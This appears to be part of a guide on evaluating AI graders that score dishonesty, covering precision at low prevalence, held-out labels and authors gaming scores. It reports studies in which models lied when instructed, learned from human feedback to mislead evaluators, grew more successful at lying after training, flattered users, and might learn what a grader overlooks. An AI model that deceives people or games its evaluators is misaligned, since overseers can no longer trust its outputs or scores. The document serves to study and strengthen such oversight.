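Even graders that pass the same test can give different figures. When Claude Haiku 4.5 re-graded conversations from three models, the lying rates it reported differed from GPT-5.1's by 6.8 percentage points on average and by as much as 16. Some of the difference came from badly formatted output, which the software counted as "no lie". Both graders found more lying when the agents were told to lie, so broad comparisons were safer than exact percentages.

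### Testing the readers

Examples with known answers can test readers as well as graders. KnownLieBench reports how often customers caught a lie, but those customers were AI models too, so the figures don't measure how well people catch lies. Plainspoken could show similar conversations, or its own altered posts, to real readers. If readers catch 80% of altered quotations but only 30% of missing facts, a lack of complaints about omissions is weak evidence that no facts are missing.

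The site can also test the dispute process. Suppose a panel of volunteers sees 100 invented posts with scores, and the staff have made 50 of the scores wrong on purpose. The volunteers dispute 15 of the wrong scores and five of the correct ones. They have found 30% of the errors, and 75% of their disputes are justified.

The site should run this test with volunteers who know that some posts are made up, not on its public pages, where residents might believe a planted falsehood. Volunteers who expect faults will probably look harder than ordinary readers, so the 30% is likely optimistic.

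The 75% is also misleading because half of the scores in the test were wrong, while perhaps 10% are wrong on the live site. If volunteers disputed wrong and correct scores at the same rates as in the test, then among 1,000 live scores they would dispute 30 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 correct ones, so only 25% of their disputes would be justified.

### When dishonesty is rare

The same thing happens to the grader's flags. The share of flags that are right is called *precision*. For the grader in the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, it falls as dishonesty becomes rarer:

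| Share of posts that are dishonest | Correct flags per 1,000 posts | Wrong flags per 1,000 posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The grader is equally good in every row. At 2%, it would wrongly accuse about six authors for each one it caught.

A limit on the share of flags that are wrong, like the one in KnownLieBench, applies only to the mix of lies and honest items in the test. If half of the test items are lies, a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 gets 10% of its flags wrong and passes. If 2% of the items on the live site are lies, the same grader gets 84% of its flags wrong. A site should set its limits on sensitivity and specificity, then calculate precision from the share of dishonest posts it expects.

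GPT-5.1's specificity seems to have been much higher than 0.90 in these conversations. Across 16 models, it flagged at most 2.1% of any model's conversations when the agents had no reason to lie. Even if all of those flags were wrong, its specificity there was about 98%. Having to quote the lie probably helped, and Plainspoken could similarly ignore any flag that doesn't identify a passage or a missing fact. But a very low rate of lying is hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8's highest rate when instructed to lie was 1.56%, or one conversation in 64, and somebody would have to read that conversation to know whether the model lied or the grader made a mistake.

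At 2% prevalence, the grader in the table would need a specificity of about 98.4% for half of its flags to be right. Adding a human reviewer may be easier. If the reviewer confirms 90% of the correct flags and rejects 95% of the wrong ones, about 14 correct flags and five wrong ones remain per 1,000 posts, which raises precision from 14% to about 75%. The reviewer has to read all 114 flagged posts, and would do worse if they tended to make the same mistakes as the grader.

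Rare faults also make sensitivity hard to measure. A random sample of 200 posts would contain about four dishonest ones, and with four, the grader's measured sensitivity could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The same sample would contain about 196 honest posts, enough to estimate specificity to within about four percentage points. Plainspoken can measure specificity on random posts and use planted faults to estimate sensitivity roughly. It should also have people read some posts the grader passed, in case authors are misleading readers in ways the staff never thought to plant.

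### When authors learn to please the grader

So far, the authors haven't been trying to beat the grader. If Plainspoken shows authors their score before they publish, they can keep rewriting a misleading post until it passes. A grader with a sensitivity of 80% passes one misleading draft in five. If every draft had the same independent chance of passing, the grader would stop only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of authors who were willing to write five drafts. Testing the grader on last year's held-out posts wouldn't reveal this problem, because its sensitivity on them would still be 80%.

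An AI model can learn to do this in training. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback taught models to mislead their human evaluators. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, described earlier, raised a similar problem with users' approval.

KnownLieBench's researchers also ran a training experiment of their own. They had Llama 3.1 8B handle many complaints, selected the most honest conversations, and trained the model further on those. They selected them in two ways:

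| How the researchers selected honest conversations | Rate of lying before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| The customer received what they were owed, according to the company's system | 51% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 found no lie | 47% | 45% |

Only the first reduction was statistically clear. After training on conversations selected by the grader's verdict, 76% of the model's remaining lies succeeded in conversations where it had no incentive to lie, up from 41% before training. This estimate is rough. The same thing happened when the researchers selected conversations that GPT-5.1 had flagged as lies, so the cause was probably something about training on these conversations rather than the attempt to make the model honest.

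This is some evidence that a factual check can be a better training signal than a grader's opinion, but it doesn't show that the model learned to fool the grader. GPT-5.1 both selected the conversations and scored the results, so if the model had learned to lie in ways that GPT-5.1 overlooks, it would have appeared more honest. To detect that, people would have to label conversations from before and after training without knowing which were which. If the grader's scores rose but the people's didn't, the model would have learned to please the grader.

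*EUDAIMONIA* guarded against part of this problem by keeping some of its test secret. It published 969 opening messages in May 2026 but withheld 229 longer conversations. Of the models tested, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, released that September, broke the fewest rules on the public messages (13.8% and 19.2% of checks) and in the secret conversations (20.1% and 24.0%). So their good results don't seem to come from memorising the public messages. But the same grader, Claude Opus 4.6, marked both parts, so a model that had learned what this grader overlooks would do well in the secret conversations too.

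Secret questions showed that a model's public results can be a poor guide to how it does in longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on the public messages but 11th and 14th of 16 in the secret conversations, largely because they flattered users and imitated human speech more often there.

### When to renew the labels

Plainspoken doesn't need new labels every time something changes:

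| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| A supplier updated the model behind the grader | Run the new version on the existing held-out posts |
| The site changed a line of the rubric | Recheck the labels that the line affects |
| Authors took up a new topic, or began writing with a new AI model | Label a new random sample |
| The staff used the held-out set to choose between graders | Label a new held-out set |

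Choosing the best of several graders by their results on a held-out set can overstate its accuracy. If the staff test ten graders, each with a true accuracy of 85%, on 200 held-out posts, the standard error of each result is about 2.5 percentage points. If the graders' errors are independent, the best result will average about 89%, and the staff would report a four-point improvement that came entirely from luck. The false gain would be smaller if the graders' errors overlapped, but the staff would still need a new set of labels to find out how much of the measured improvement was real.

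Authors' adaptation is harder to date, because nobody announces that they have worked out how to please the grader. Plainspoken could have reviewers score 100 random posts each month, without seeing the grader's scores, and track the gap between the two averages. Suppose that in January the grader's average is 64 and the reviewers' is 60, and that by June the grader's average has risen to 72 while the reviewers' is still 60. If the gap on individual posts has a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the change is:

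√(15²/100 + 15²/100) ≈ 2.1

An eight-point change is nearly four times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The staff should first rerun the grader on the January posts. If those posts score eight points higher than they did in January, the grader has changed. If they get the same scores, the posts have changed, and the site needs new labels for the kind of writing that now gets high scores.
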